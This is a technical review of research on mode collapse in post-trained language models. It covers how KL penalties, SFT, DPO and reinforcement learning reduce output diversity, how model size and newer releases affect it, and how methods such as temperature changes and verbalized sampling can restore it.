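*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that, with a KL penalty, the policy "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". The proof assumes that the reference model gives every possible answer a nonzero probability. The best policy multiplies each of these probabilities by a positive number, so none of them becomes zero.

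The proof is correct, but a possible answer can still be very unlikely. When the odds between two names are 22,000 to 1, for example, the effective number of answers is only 1.0005. A user who asked for a name every day would wait about 60 years, on average, to get the less likely one.

The KL penalty protects variety more when its coefficient β is larger. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the optimal policy can't reduce any answer's probability from the reference model's by more than a factor of exp(1/β). At β = 1, an answer that the reference model gives 10% of the time keeps a probability of at least 3.7%. At β = 0.01, the factor exceeds 10^43, so the penalty guarantees almost nothing.

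Segerie was right that leaving out the KL penalty encourages mode collapse. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the penalty itself, but in their own formula, weakening the penalty by lowering β makes the loss worse. As they show, raising β preserves variety but also holds the policy closer to the reference model, including where the reference model's answers are poor.

GX-Chen and colleagues' theory is strongest when rewards differ and β is small. It can't account for the collapse in their test with the numbers 1 and 2, where the rewards were equal.

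Their results on ordinary creative requests were much milder. They trained Qwen3-1.7B against a reward model with two standard algorithms and counted how many meaningfully different answers it gave. The average was 4.01 before training and 3.96 or 3.88 afterwards, depending on the algorithm, which is well within the margin of error. Variety of meaning, measured with embeddings, fell by about 12%, while variety of wording rose. Developers usually stop training long before a policy reaches its optimum, so we can't infer from a sharply concentrated optimum how much variety a finished model has lost.

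## Which stage of training removes variety, and how much of the loss matters?

Supervised fine-tuning can remove more variety than DPO or reinforcement learning, and how much it removes depends heavily on the training examples. Some of the lost variety is wrong answers, which few users will miss. Losing the rest matters most to people who sample a model many times, use the consistency of its answers to judge whether they are right, or ask it questions on which people disagree.

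### SFT and RLHF compared

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared how SFT and RLHF affect output variety and performance on unfamiliar prompts. Earlier studies had mostly tested RLHF models on the kinds of prompt used in training. Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B, an early base model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF at β = 0.05. For instruction following, they used models that another project had trained from LLaMA 7B in much the same way.

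GPT-4 judged the models' outputs against reference answers. The RLHF models generally did better than the SFT models, both on prompts like those in training and on unfamiliar ones, such as news articles for a model trained to summarise Reddit posts.

Kirk and colleagues measured variety by drawing 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and comparing their wording, their embeddings and how often they contradicted one another. RLHF substantially reduced the variety of answers to the same prompt. Variety across different prompts fell less, and only on some measures. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that Kirk and colleagues found a loss of variety in summarisation but no meaningful difference in instruction following.

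Kirk and colleagues concluded that developers face a trade-off between generalisation and variety. Later work has weakened the evidence that RLHF generalises better than SFT. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on new versions of two decision-making tasks once the training data included varied prompts and step-by-step reasoning. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that SFT generalises well to problems whose solution methods are common enough in its training data. The advantage of RLHF may therefore be partly due to narrow SFT data.

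Kirk and colleagues used the SFT model as their baseline, so their comparison doesn't show how much variety SFT had already removed. Measuring that loss needs a different kind of test.

### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, started from the base model instead. They tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, each with 7 billion parameters. The model's developers had released a copy after every stage of training.

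Six of these versions come from two lines, Think and Instruct, which both went through SFT, DPO and then RLVR. The Think models reason at length before answering, and their SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million answers from just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models answer directly. Their SFT started from the Think line's SFT model and used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Another six versions, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

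Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, from summaries and programming to stories and contested topics. For the Think models, they compared only the final answers, not the reasoning. The table shows how much each stage changed the average embedding distance between answers, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share of base variety kept |
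|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

SFT caused the largest loss of variety in both full lines. DPO appears to have done almost no harm in the Think line, where little variety was left to remove. It cut the remaining variety by about 11% in the Think line and by 37% in the Instruct line.

SFT doesn't always reduce variety. The Instruct line's training started from the Think line's SFT model, which had kept only 38% of the base model's variety, and a second round of SFT on broader data raised this to 62%. DPO also increased variety slightly on a few mathematics and programming tasks.

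The two lines lost variety by different routes but ended at a similar level. The effective number of answers, measured by the Vendi score, fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in both. The answers lost more variety in meaning than in wording. On story prompts, the Think model used a much wider range of words and phrases than the base model, but the embedding distance between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

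Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first, to see whether reasoning had narrowed their answers. They conclude that this recovers no variety and only lowers accuracy. Their detailed results support this on most tasks but not on summarisation. For summaries of Reddit posts, the distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also became much worse, which may explain much of the extra variety.

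The study covers one family of models at one size. It also used a temperature of 0.6 throughout, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. The lower temperature probably made the base model's answers less varied, in which case the true losses are larger. Most importantly for RLHF, the reinforcement learning stage relied mainly on rewards that a program could check, so the small changes at that stage don't show what training against a reward model would have done.

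### Why SFT removes so much

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep fall in the Think line to its two teachers, whose answers were probably much alike. A model trained to imitate a narrow range of answers will produce a narrow range itself, even without training on a reward. But the two lines differed in starting point and format as well as number of teachers, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

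*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) tests the effect of the data more cleanly. It selected either similar or diverse solutions from the same pool for SFT, then applied the same reinforcement learning to both models. With Olmo 3 7B, the model trained on diverse solutions solved a share of problems within eight attempts that was 16.9 percentage points higher, on types of puzzle that neither model had seen during SFT. It solved 1,133 problems that the other model missed, and missed 53 that the other solved. The choice of SFT examples therefore still affected the models after the same reinforcement learning.

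The length of SFT matters too. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compared three copies of a model, each given a different amount of SFT.

| Amount of SFT | Entropy per token | Solved at first attempt | Extra solved with more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little | 0.281 | 9.7% | 13.7 points |
| Moderate | 0.184 | 15.2% | 15.3 points |
| Too much | 0.024 | 15.8% | 11.2 points |

Moving from moderate to excessive SFT raised first-attempt accuracy by 0.6 points but lowered the share of problems solved with repeated attempts from 30.5% to 27.0%. A developer who measured only first-attempt accuracy would therefore have trained for too long.

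### Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty

None of the reinforcement learning in the Olmo 3 study used a KL penalty, yet the RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety. Segerie wrote that leaving out the penalty results in mode collapse, but it doesn't always, at least with checked rewards and the amount of training these models received.

The result is less impressive than it looks because training changed the RL-Zero models so little, and a model that changes little will keep most of its variety with or without a KL penalty. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the RL-Zero models answered 50–61% correctly at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. Judges preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

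The kind of reward also mattered. The RL-Zero model rewarded for following checkable instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, while one rewarded for working code kept 88%. In the Instruct line, reinforcement learning came after SFT and DPO, and it still removed 37 points of the base model's variety on one task, GSM8K.

Karouzos and colleagues suggest that training without a KL penalty can partly reverse the narrowing caused by DPO. The Think line gained 4 points during this training, but the Instruct line lost 5. The study had no matching run with a penalty, so its results can't show whether removing the penalty helped.

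### Models that are too varied

All these percentages use the base model as the standard, which assumes that its variety was about right. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares models with people instead. It measures the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match, or their average similarity where exact matches are rare, and divides the model's figure by the human one:

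$$R = \frac{\sum_y q(y)^2}{\sum_y p(y)^2}$$

Here q(y) is the probability of an answer from the model and p(y) is its probability among people. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers repeat more often than people's do, and a ratio below 1 means less often. If people split evenly between "Pebble" and "Misty" but a model splits 90/10, the ratio is 0.82/0.50, or 1.64. If people split 90/10 and the model splits 73/27, the ratio is 0.74.

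*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tested four small instruction-tuned models. Three were too uniform on survey questions, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. The ratios below 1 mean that some models' programs varied more in structure than programs written by people.

Further SFT on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions. In theory, the gap between the two matching probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's, so a divergence of 0.01 nats allows a gap of at most 0.1. By this reasoning, SFT has no built-in tendency towards collapse, but it reproduces whatever distribution its data come from, so a model trained on two million answers from two teachers would learn to be as uniform as those teachers.

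Matching the variety of human answers is not always the right goal. Some people get the capital of Australia wrong, for example, and an assistant should not repeat their mistakes at the same rate.

### When less variety is an improvement

Paul Christiano made a similar point in reply to janus's 2022 post about text-davinci-002. Suppose someone asks whether a statement is true and the model puts the probability at 80%. A base model that imitates text might answer "yes" 80% of the time and "no" the rest. Christiano argued that an assistant should say "probably" every time, which would be more useful even though its answers would have no entropy.

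With the first approach, two people who asked the same question would get contradictory answers 32% of the time, and neither would learn that the model was unsure. With the second, the model would state its uncertainty in the answer. Christiano accepted that low entropy can be undesirable for other requests, and thought OpenAI should offer both kinds of model.

His argument works well for questions of fact, provided the model outputs "probably". A model that outputs "yes" every time has the same low entropy but has lost the information about uncertainty. The argument is much weaker for naming a kitten or opening a story, where there is no uncertainty to report and a single answer can't convey the alternatives.

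To find out how much of the lost variety was worth keeping, Karouzos and colleagues looked separately at correct answers. If a model stops answering "Earl Grey" when asked for a one-word name, it has lost variety by removing an error. If it also stops answering "Misty", it has narrowed its range of good answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, they calculated how much of the fall in variety remained when they counted only the correct ones:

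$$\text{share due to narrowing} = \frac{D_{\text{correct}}^{\text{base}} - D_{\text{correct}}^{\text{final}}}{D_{\text{all}}^{\text{base}} - D_{\text{all}}^{\text{final}}}$$

Each D is an average embedding distance. For example, if the distance among all answers falls from 0.40 to 0.20 and the distance among correct answers falls from 0.30 to 0.18, narrowing among correct answers accounts for 60% of the loss (0.12 of 0.20).

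| Task | Share of the loss due to narrowing |
|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable conditions) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programming problems) | 38% |
| HumanEval (programming problems) | less than 10% |

On programming tasks, training mostly removed errors, while on IFEval it mostly narrowed the range of acceptable answers. This difference explains much of the disagreement among researchers about whether lost variety is harmful.

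The split is only approximate. IFEval counts an answer as correct if it meets conditions such as a required format, even if the answer is otherwise poor, so some of the 83% may be the loss of bad answers that happened to satisfy the checker. For programs, the split may instead understate the loss of variety among good answers, because general text embeddings can miss differences in how a program works. Karouzos and colleagues also compared the structure of correct programs and found those from the Think model much more alike than those from the base model, although their figures for the two models come from different test sets.

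The narrowing on GSM8K was small in absolute terms. The base model's correct answers had an effective number of about 1.7, and those of the finished models 1.3–1.6. A school arithmetic problem usually has one sensible solution, so there was little variety to lose. Stories lost more, with their effective number falling from 6.9 to about 2.6, yet a language model acting as judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The judge saw only one pair at a time, so it could not detect that the finished models' stories resembled one another.

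### Fewer useful second attempts

Taking a majority vote over several answers helps only if the answers differ. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but the finished Think model's by only 0.4.

That comparison exaggerates the effect of losing variety, since a model that is 93% accurate has little room to improve, and the base model with 16 attempts still did worse than the Think model with one. A fairer test compares models with equal accuracy. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning both got about 49% right at the first attempt. Voting added 15 points for the RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were twice as varied, and 7 points for the Think model.

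If a program can check the answers, voting is unnecessary and pass@k is the relevant measure. The Think model solved 87.7% of HumanEval problems at the first attempt, compared with 81.2% for the Instruct model. But with 16 attempts, the Instruct model solved 98.2% and the Think model 95.7%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) began a dispute about what such reversals mean. It compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics set, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

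For example, suppose half of a set of problems are fairly easy and half are hard. The base model solves an easy problem in 20% of attempts and a hard one in 2%. RLVR raises the success rate on easy problems to 90% but lowers it to zero on hard ones.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 8 | 49% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't teach it new ways to reason. On one competition test, the base model could solve almost all the problems that the trained model could. During one training run, accuracy on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

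A model given hundreds of attempts may guess the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They found the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. The claim that every line of reasoning already existed in the base model has weaker support, because it rests partly on a comparison of probabilities for only two problems.

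Lower entropy explains only part of the reversal. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, it improved slightly but still did worse than the base model. With a small KL penalty (β = 0.001), first-attempt accuracy was similar but pass@128 was much lower than without one. In theory, a penalty should have the opposite effect, although this was a single comparison at a very low strength.

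*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes this conclusion. It claims that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model if the training problems follow a planned order, called a curriculum. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much more training would change their result. Their experiments used models of up to 32 billion parameters and the training recipes of early 2025, so they show only that RLVR can reduce the range of problems a model solves.

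Losing variety also doesn't always reduce that range. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained by SFT on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, and it beat its base model at every number of attempts. DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the two teachers whose answers so sharply reduced Olmo 3's variety. The studies used different models and measures, but together they suggest that a strong teacher can make a model's answers more alike and still enable it to solve more problems.

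How much the loss of variety matters depends on the user. A drop in pass@256 matters to someone who can generate 256 answers and reliably check them. Most people ask once, and for them the trained model is clearly better.

### Weaker signs of uncertainty

Variety across repeated answers also helps users detect mistakes. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, anyone who compared the answers could tell that they were unreliable. If a model gave the same wrong date three times, the date would seem reliable. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the method, connects the loss of calibration after RLHF with a distribution skewed towards the most likely answers.

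Majority voting lowers accuracy when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and a popular misconception 60% of the time. A majority vote over 16 attempts is then right only about 21% of the time, if ties are broken at random. Karouzos and colleagues saw this on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where voting lowered the accuracy of every model. The base model's accuracy fell too, so lost variety can't be the only cause.

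The kind of assistant Christiano prefers would avoid the problem by stating its uncertainty in words. But stated confidence is also often poorly calibrated, so for now users may lose one signal without gaining a reliable replacement.

### Narrower views on contested questions

Some of the largest losses in the Olmo 3 study were on PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics. Embedding distance on PRISM fell by 78% in both the Think and Instruct lines.

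This doesn't prove that the models had dropped particular opinions, because a model that always sets out both sides of an argument would also give very uniform answers. Such a model might serve users better than one that picks a side at random. A classifier still found contradictions between the Think model's answers, but Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the model was expressing several views or was incoherent.

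A narrow default is also less serious if users can override it. A cooking assistant may suggest recipes with meat by default, as long as it switches when someone says they are vegan. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether models keep the ability to switch, which they call steerability.

The researchers used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained models to favor one side and then asked them to answer from the other side. They applied SFT to versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. They also applied DPO to GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF to Llama 3.1.

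Under SFT, the models soon chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions when the prompt didn't specify a view. With further training, they also became worse at taking the other side when explicitly told to. DPO and RLHF had the same two effects, and a weaker KL penalty increased the loss of steerability. The change carried over to questions about work and family, which the researchers had excluded from the training data, and to answers in the model's own words, where steerability declined later.

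Only a small share of the steering failures occurred because the models could identify the other view but refused to adopt it. Dierking and colleagues tested this by describing a view and asking the models which of the two answers expressed it. The models also got this wrong on most of the questions where steering had failed. Further training on these recognition questions alone restored much of the lost steerability and left the default view mostly unchanged.

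This is good evidence that training towards one set of values can damage a model's ability to represent others, not just its tendency to do so. But the experiments were deliberately extreme, because nearly all the training data favoured the same side. Commercial assistants learn from many kinds of examples, including requests to write from different points of view, so they may lose much less.

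## Does mode collapse lessen as models grow?

Mode collapse doesn't seem to lessen with size alone. Larger tuned models usually give fewer different answers than smaller ones from the same family, although some of the smaller models' variety consists of poor answers. A larger model may still be better at giving varied answers when a user asks for them.

### Comparing sizes within a family

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 1,100 requests that each have many good answers, such as "Tell me a riddle". The researchers wrote 100 of the requests and took the rest from real conversations with ChatGPT. Each model answered each request ten times at a temperature of 1.

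To count the different answers, the researchers labelled 1,000 pairs of answers by hand and trained a classifier on the labels. Two answers counted as different if someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot but different names counted as one. The paper gives the classifier's accuracy on 100 test pairs as 79% in the main text but 71% in an appendix.

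They also calculated a usefulness score out of 10. A reward model rated each answer, repeats scored zero, and each successive answer counted 20% less than the one before, because a user might not ask for another. Ten copies of a perfect answer would score 2.2, while ten different answers each rated 4 would score 4.

| Model | Usefulness | Different answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.63 | 5.66 |
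| Gemma 2 9B | 3.93 | 3.25 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.77 | 3.03 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.81 | 6.74 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.24 | 5.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.76 | 5.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.87 | 2.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.39 | 3.20 |

The largest Gemma 2 model gave 46% fewer distinct answers than the smallest. The Llama models come from three releases, but within Llama 3.1, the 405B model gave 39% fewer distinct answers than the 8B model. But Llama 3.1 405B gave more varied answers than the newer 70B model, and GPT-4o gave slightly more varied answers than GPT-4o mini (2.88 against 2.65).

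Llama 3.2 1B gave the largest number of different answers of all 20 models, but it scored lower on usefulness than the 8B model, so many of its answers must have been poor. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found a similar trade-off in the Llama and Qwen families. Smaller models repeated themselves less and larger ones gave better answers, so medium-sized models (Llama 8B and Qwen 14B) did best overall on the 100 handwritten requests. The apparent variety of the smallest models can be nonsense, as it was for the two tiny models in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*.

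### Variety in claims about the world

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, studied facts and opinions instead of riddles and stories. They asked 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT families about 155 topics, from democracy to the Falklands War. They asked about each topic in 200 ways, such as requesting an essay.

Llama 3.1 70B split the answers into about 70 million separate claims. A smaller model then compared each claim with the six most similar ones and grouped two claims together if each implied the other. This separates statements that have similar embeddings but different meanings. For example, "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and its negation had an embedding similarity of 0.94.

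For each topic, Wright and colleagues calculated the effective number of different claims. Samples from more varied models miss more rare claims, so the researchers estimated how much of each model's range its sample covered and trimmed the samples to equal coverage. The estimate is based on how many claims appear only once, much like the estimate of unseen birthdays in the work on hallucination. If 200 of 1,000 claims appear once, the sample covers about 80% of what the model is likely to claim.

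GPT-5 was the most varied model, with an average of 2,621 effective claims per topic, more than five times as many as GPT-4o. Text from up to 40 Google results had 3,110, which is 18.7% more than GPT-5. GPT-5 was therefore about 15.7% less varied than search, but NDTV's *Narrower Range, Uniform Responses* reversed the comparison and reported that it was at least 18.7% less varied. The comparison is also between one model and dozens of web pages, which few people would read in full.

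Giving the models extracts from search results raised the average number of effective claims from about 940 to about 1,600. The gain was larger for countries whose search results were more varied (a correlation of 0.73).

Larger models produced less varied output. The baseline for medium-sized models was 910 effective claims. Models with up to 8 billion parameters had 219 more and those with at least 27 billion had 186 fewer, which puts the large models about 36% below the small ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more of their training text, which narrows what they say about a topic.

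At similar sizes, newer models were usually more varied than older ones, except in the Qwen family. This is consistent with larger models being less varied than smaller ones of the same generation. Suppose a small model and a large one have 900 and 600 effective claims in one generation, and 1,500 and 1,000 in the next. The new large model is more varied than both old models but less varied than the new small one. Something other than size must have improved between generations, such as the training data or the post-training.

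There are two reasons for caution about the size effect. The measure counts false claims as well as true ones, so a model that gives a different birthday every time scores as more varied than one that always gives the right date. Smaller models generally have less factual knowledge, and Wright and colleagues didn't check how much of these models' extra variety came from true claims. The effect also disappeared when they compared the embeddings of whole answers, the method Jiang and colleagues used in *Artificial Hivemind*. Embeddings are a cruder measure of claims, but the result shows that the effect depends on how researchers measure variety.

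### The newest models

The newest model in that study dates from August 2025. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) tested 105 models, up to GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 96 requests for a single word, such as "Name a tree". Most models answered each request eight times. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers to "Name a tree", whereas 31% of American undergraduates in an older study named it first.

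Parikh scored each answer a by how rare it was among the other models' answers. Leaving out a small correction for answers that no other model gave, the score is

$$s(a) = -\log_2(\text{share of other models' answers that are } a)$$

An answer scores 1 bit if it makes up half of the other models' answers, and 2 bits if it makes up a quarter. A low average means a model gives the same answers as other models. Models that repeated themselves less tended to score higher, although the score doesn't directly measure repetition.

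The scores fell over successive releases of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen. GPT-3.5 scored 2.06 bits, for example, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.24. Claude models' scores also fell until Opus 4.5, which had the lowest score of all at 1.00. But several later Claude models gave less common answers, and Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98. Across six major developers, the downward trend was no longer statistically significant once Parikh compared small models with small ones and flagships with flagships.

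This is less encouraging than the trend Wright and colleagues found, but the two studies measure different things. A newer model can include more facts in an essay about forests and still answer "oak" whenever someone asks it to name a tree. Neither study found an improvement in the Qwen family.

### Is size the cause?

Small open models in Parikh's test averaged 2.33 bits, compared with 1.54 for models from the leading US developers. But these groups differ in much more than size. Larger models often receive more post-training. Developers also seldom publish the base model alongside the tuned one, so outsiders usually can't measure how varied each model's output was before tuning.

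Post-training can make a large difference on its own. DeepSeek developed V3-0324 and V3.2 from the same base model, but V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, and V3.2 in only 7. V3.2 also scored twice as high, at 3.23 bits against 1.61. When Parikh turned off reasoning in 25 models that allowed this, their average score rose from 1.54 to 2.10 bits. A large model that reasons by default could therefore look more uniform than a small one that answers directly, even if size had no effect.

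Parikh also followed two sizes of Olmo through training, using the versions released after each stage. The table shows the average entropy of each version's answers in bits (one bit is 0.69 nats).

| Stage | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.04 | 3.19 |
| SFT | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| DPO | 1.49 | 1.15 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.43 | 1.09 |

The base models were about equally varied, but the larger one lost more variety in tuning. Its effective number of answers fell from about 9 to 2.1, while the smaller model's fell from about 8 to 2.7. This suggests that the same kind of tuning may reduce variety more in a larger model, but the comparison covers only one pair of models, from slightly different releases. Some of the base models' variety also comes from text that doesn't answer the question.

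Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested longer answers from Tülu 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters and Olmo 3 at 7 and 32 billion. At every size, answers to the same request were already very similar after SFT, and DPO and RLVR made them only slightly more similar.

*Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) compared the effects of size and tuning in another model family. It grouped similar answers and measured the share that fell into the largest group. The median share was 38% for a base model with 3 billion parameters and 97% for the tuned version. A tuned model with 7 billion parameters reached 100%, but it was tested on only 20 prompts. Tuning had a much larger effect than size in this comparison. The base model's answers were also much worse, so its variety was of little practical use.

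### Why a larger model can still collapse

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty contains the reference model, the reward and β, but not the number of parameters. If the reward favours one answer and β is small, training pushes a larger model to concentrate on that answer just as it does a smaller one, and the larger model may match the best policy more closely.

More preference data doesn't change this incentive to concentrate either, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out. Suppose 60% of all possible raters prefer "Pebble" to "Misty". A sample of 100 comparisons might give an estimate anywhere from about 50% to 70%, while 10,000 would give one within about one percentage point of 60%. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, a true 60% majority led to "Pebble" about 98% of the time, so a more accurate estimate still gives a policy that rarely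 outputs "Misty". More SFT on varied human answers can help, though.

Some of the tendency may also come from pre-training. Fortier and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the five subjects they planned to test. The tuned model still had a favourite metaphor for four of the five. Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich had no visible effect on the model's habit of comparing time to a river. The model needed five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor about time to learn it.

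The researchers also brought out these favourites without any training. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before a request for a metaphor about time, the base version of Llama produced a river metaphor in 87% of responses. Without those words, its metaphors were much more varied. Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT reveals and amplifies preferences already present in the base model. If so, a larger base model would probably learn the same common associations from the same text.

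Their experiments are better at explaining which answer a model favours than how strongly the model favours it. They used one small set of training examples and one kind of request, and even their results show that repeated examples can make a model favour a new answer. The DeepSeek comparison also shows that post-training can greatly change how concentrated the answers are.

Larger base models don't necessarily reproduce all the variety in their training text. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) compared real continuations of passages with continuations generated by base models. Olmo 3 7B's continuations were 12% less varied than the real ones even when sampled from its full probabilities, and 33% less varied when the most likely token was always chosen. Substantial gaps also remained in Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

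Greater capacity should remove one cause of mode collapse, since a larger model can better represent all the correct answers in the right proportions. But in Dymetman's three-token example, removing the limit on capacity didn't prevent collapse at low values of β.

### Variety on request

The best argument that scale lessens mode collapse is that larger models follow instructions better and know more possible answers. A model that says "oak" every time it is asked to name a tree may still be able to list 50 trees. Its answers would vary little by default, but a user could get more variety by asking for it.

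Zhang, Diddee and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro for an answer, then kept asking for a different one while leaving the earlier answers in the conversation. Over eight answers, all three models roughly matched the variety of eight people, who were the researchers themselves. Rewording the request or telling the model to be original helped only slightly. All three models were large, so the test doesn't show whether large models produce variety on request better than small ones.

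*No Single Best Model for Diversity* found that asking for answers in sequence produced much more variety than sampling them separately, for every model tested. On simple questions with the best prompt, the models covered more than 90% of the possible answers, and most performed similarly. Only the smallest, Qwen 0.6B, fell clearly behind. Scale may therefore make less difference on easy requests once a model is large enough to list the answers. Harder requests may leave more room for improvement. In the experiments on verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several answers with their probabilities, larger models gained more.

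The wording of the request also affects how varied the answers are. When Parikh asked 44 models for "an unusual fruit", they named 12 different fruits, compared with 4 when he asked for a fruit. But 44% of the answers were "durian", and the three most common answers made up 84%. A user who can see the earlier answers can ask for something else, but if 30 pupils each ask separately for an unusual fruit, about 13 of them are likely to get "durian".

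## Can variety be restored without losing quality?

Users can recover much of the lost variety by asking for several answers at once, often with only a small loss of quality. Developers can also train for variety by changing the reward, the penalty or the training data. Several of these methods look promising on small open models, but many reduce accuracy or usefulness somewhat, and few have been tested independently.

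### Why a higher temperature recovers little

The simplest remedy is to raise the sampling temperature, but janus found that this produced nonsense before it produced new ideas. One reason is that, with a weak KL penalty, a small difference in reward can make one good name 22,000 times as likely as another. If each name is a single token, a temperature of 1.4 reduces those odds only to about 1,300 to 1, and a temperature of 2 to about 150 to 1.

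The temperature also affects every token, so the risk of a mistake builds up over a long answer. If a higher temperature adds a 0.2% chance of a nonsensical token at each step, a 300-token answer has about a 45% chance of containing at least one. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, a small model trained with DPO wrote a story about a doctor at a temperature of 1.4, and the story broke down partway through into fragments of computer code. Above 1.5, the model's answers were nearly always nonsensical.

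Raising the temperature can change which answer is most likely. Suppose a model asked to name a kitten starts with "Peb" 60% of the time and answers "Smoky" the other 40%. After "Peb", it adds "ble" 70% of the time and "bles" 30%. "Pebble" is the most common answer, at 42%. At a temperature of 2, "Pebble" falls to 33% and "Smoky" rises to 45%, because "Pebble" depends on two uncertain choices and "Smoky" on only one.

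Some sampling methods drop unlikely tokens to keep the text readable. Min-p sampling, for example, keeps only tokens that are at least a set fraction as likely as the most likely token. Suppose that fraction is one tenth and the most likely token has a probability of 99%. If the software applies min-p before raising the temperature, it drops every other token. This prevents nonsense but doesn't restore any alternatives.

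### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues, who measured raters' preference for familiar text, also developed verbalized sampling. This usually involves prompting the model for five answers and a probability for each. The user or a program then picks one answer at random, weighting them equally or by the stated probabilities.

For example, a model might reply with "Pebble" (35%), "Misty" (25%), "Smoky" (20%), "Thimble" (12%) and "Ash" (8%). Drawing names at random with these probabilities gives an effective number of about 4.4 names, even if the model would almost always answer "Pebble" to a direct request. Someone who takes the first name on the list gets no extra variety.

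Zhang and colleagues argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request. If the request is for a joke, that response is a stock joke, but if the request is for a distribution of jokes, it contains several different ones.

They tested the method on ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. For poems, stories and jokes, it increased the embedding distance between answers to 1.6–2.1 times the distance with direct requests. They also asked people to rate pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

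| Task | Separate requests | List of answers | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list accounted for nearly all the improvement in jokes, but it made almost no difference to stories unless the prompt also asked for probabilities.

The method also recovered variety lost in training. On the poem task, the base model of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 had an average distance of 45.4%. After DPO, the average was 10.8% when the researchers asked for one poem at a time and about 30% with verbalized sampling, or two thirds of the base model's figure.

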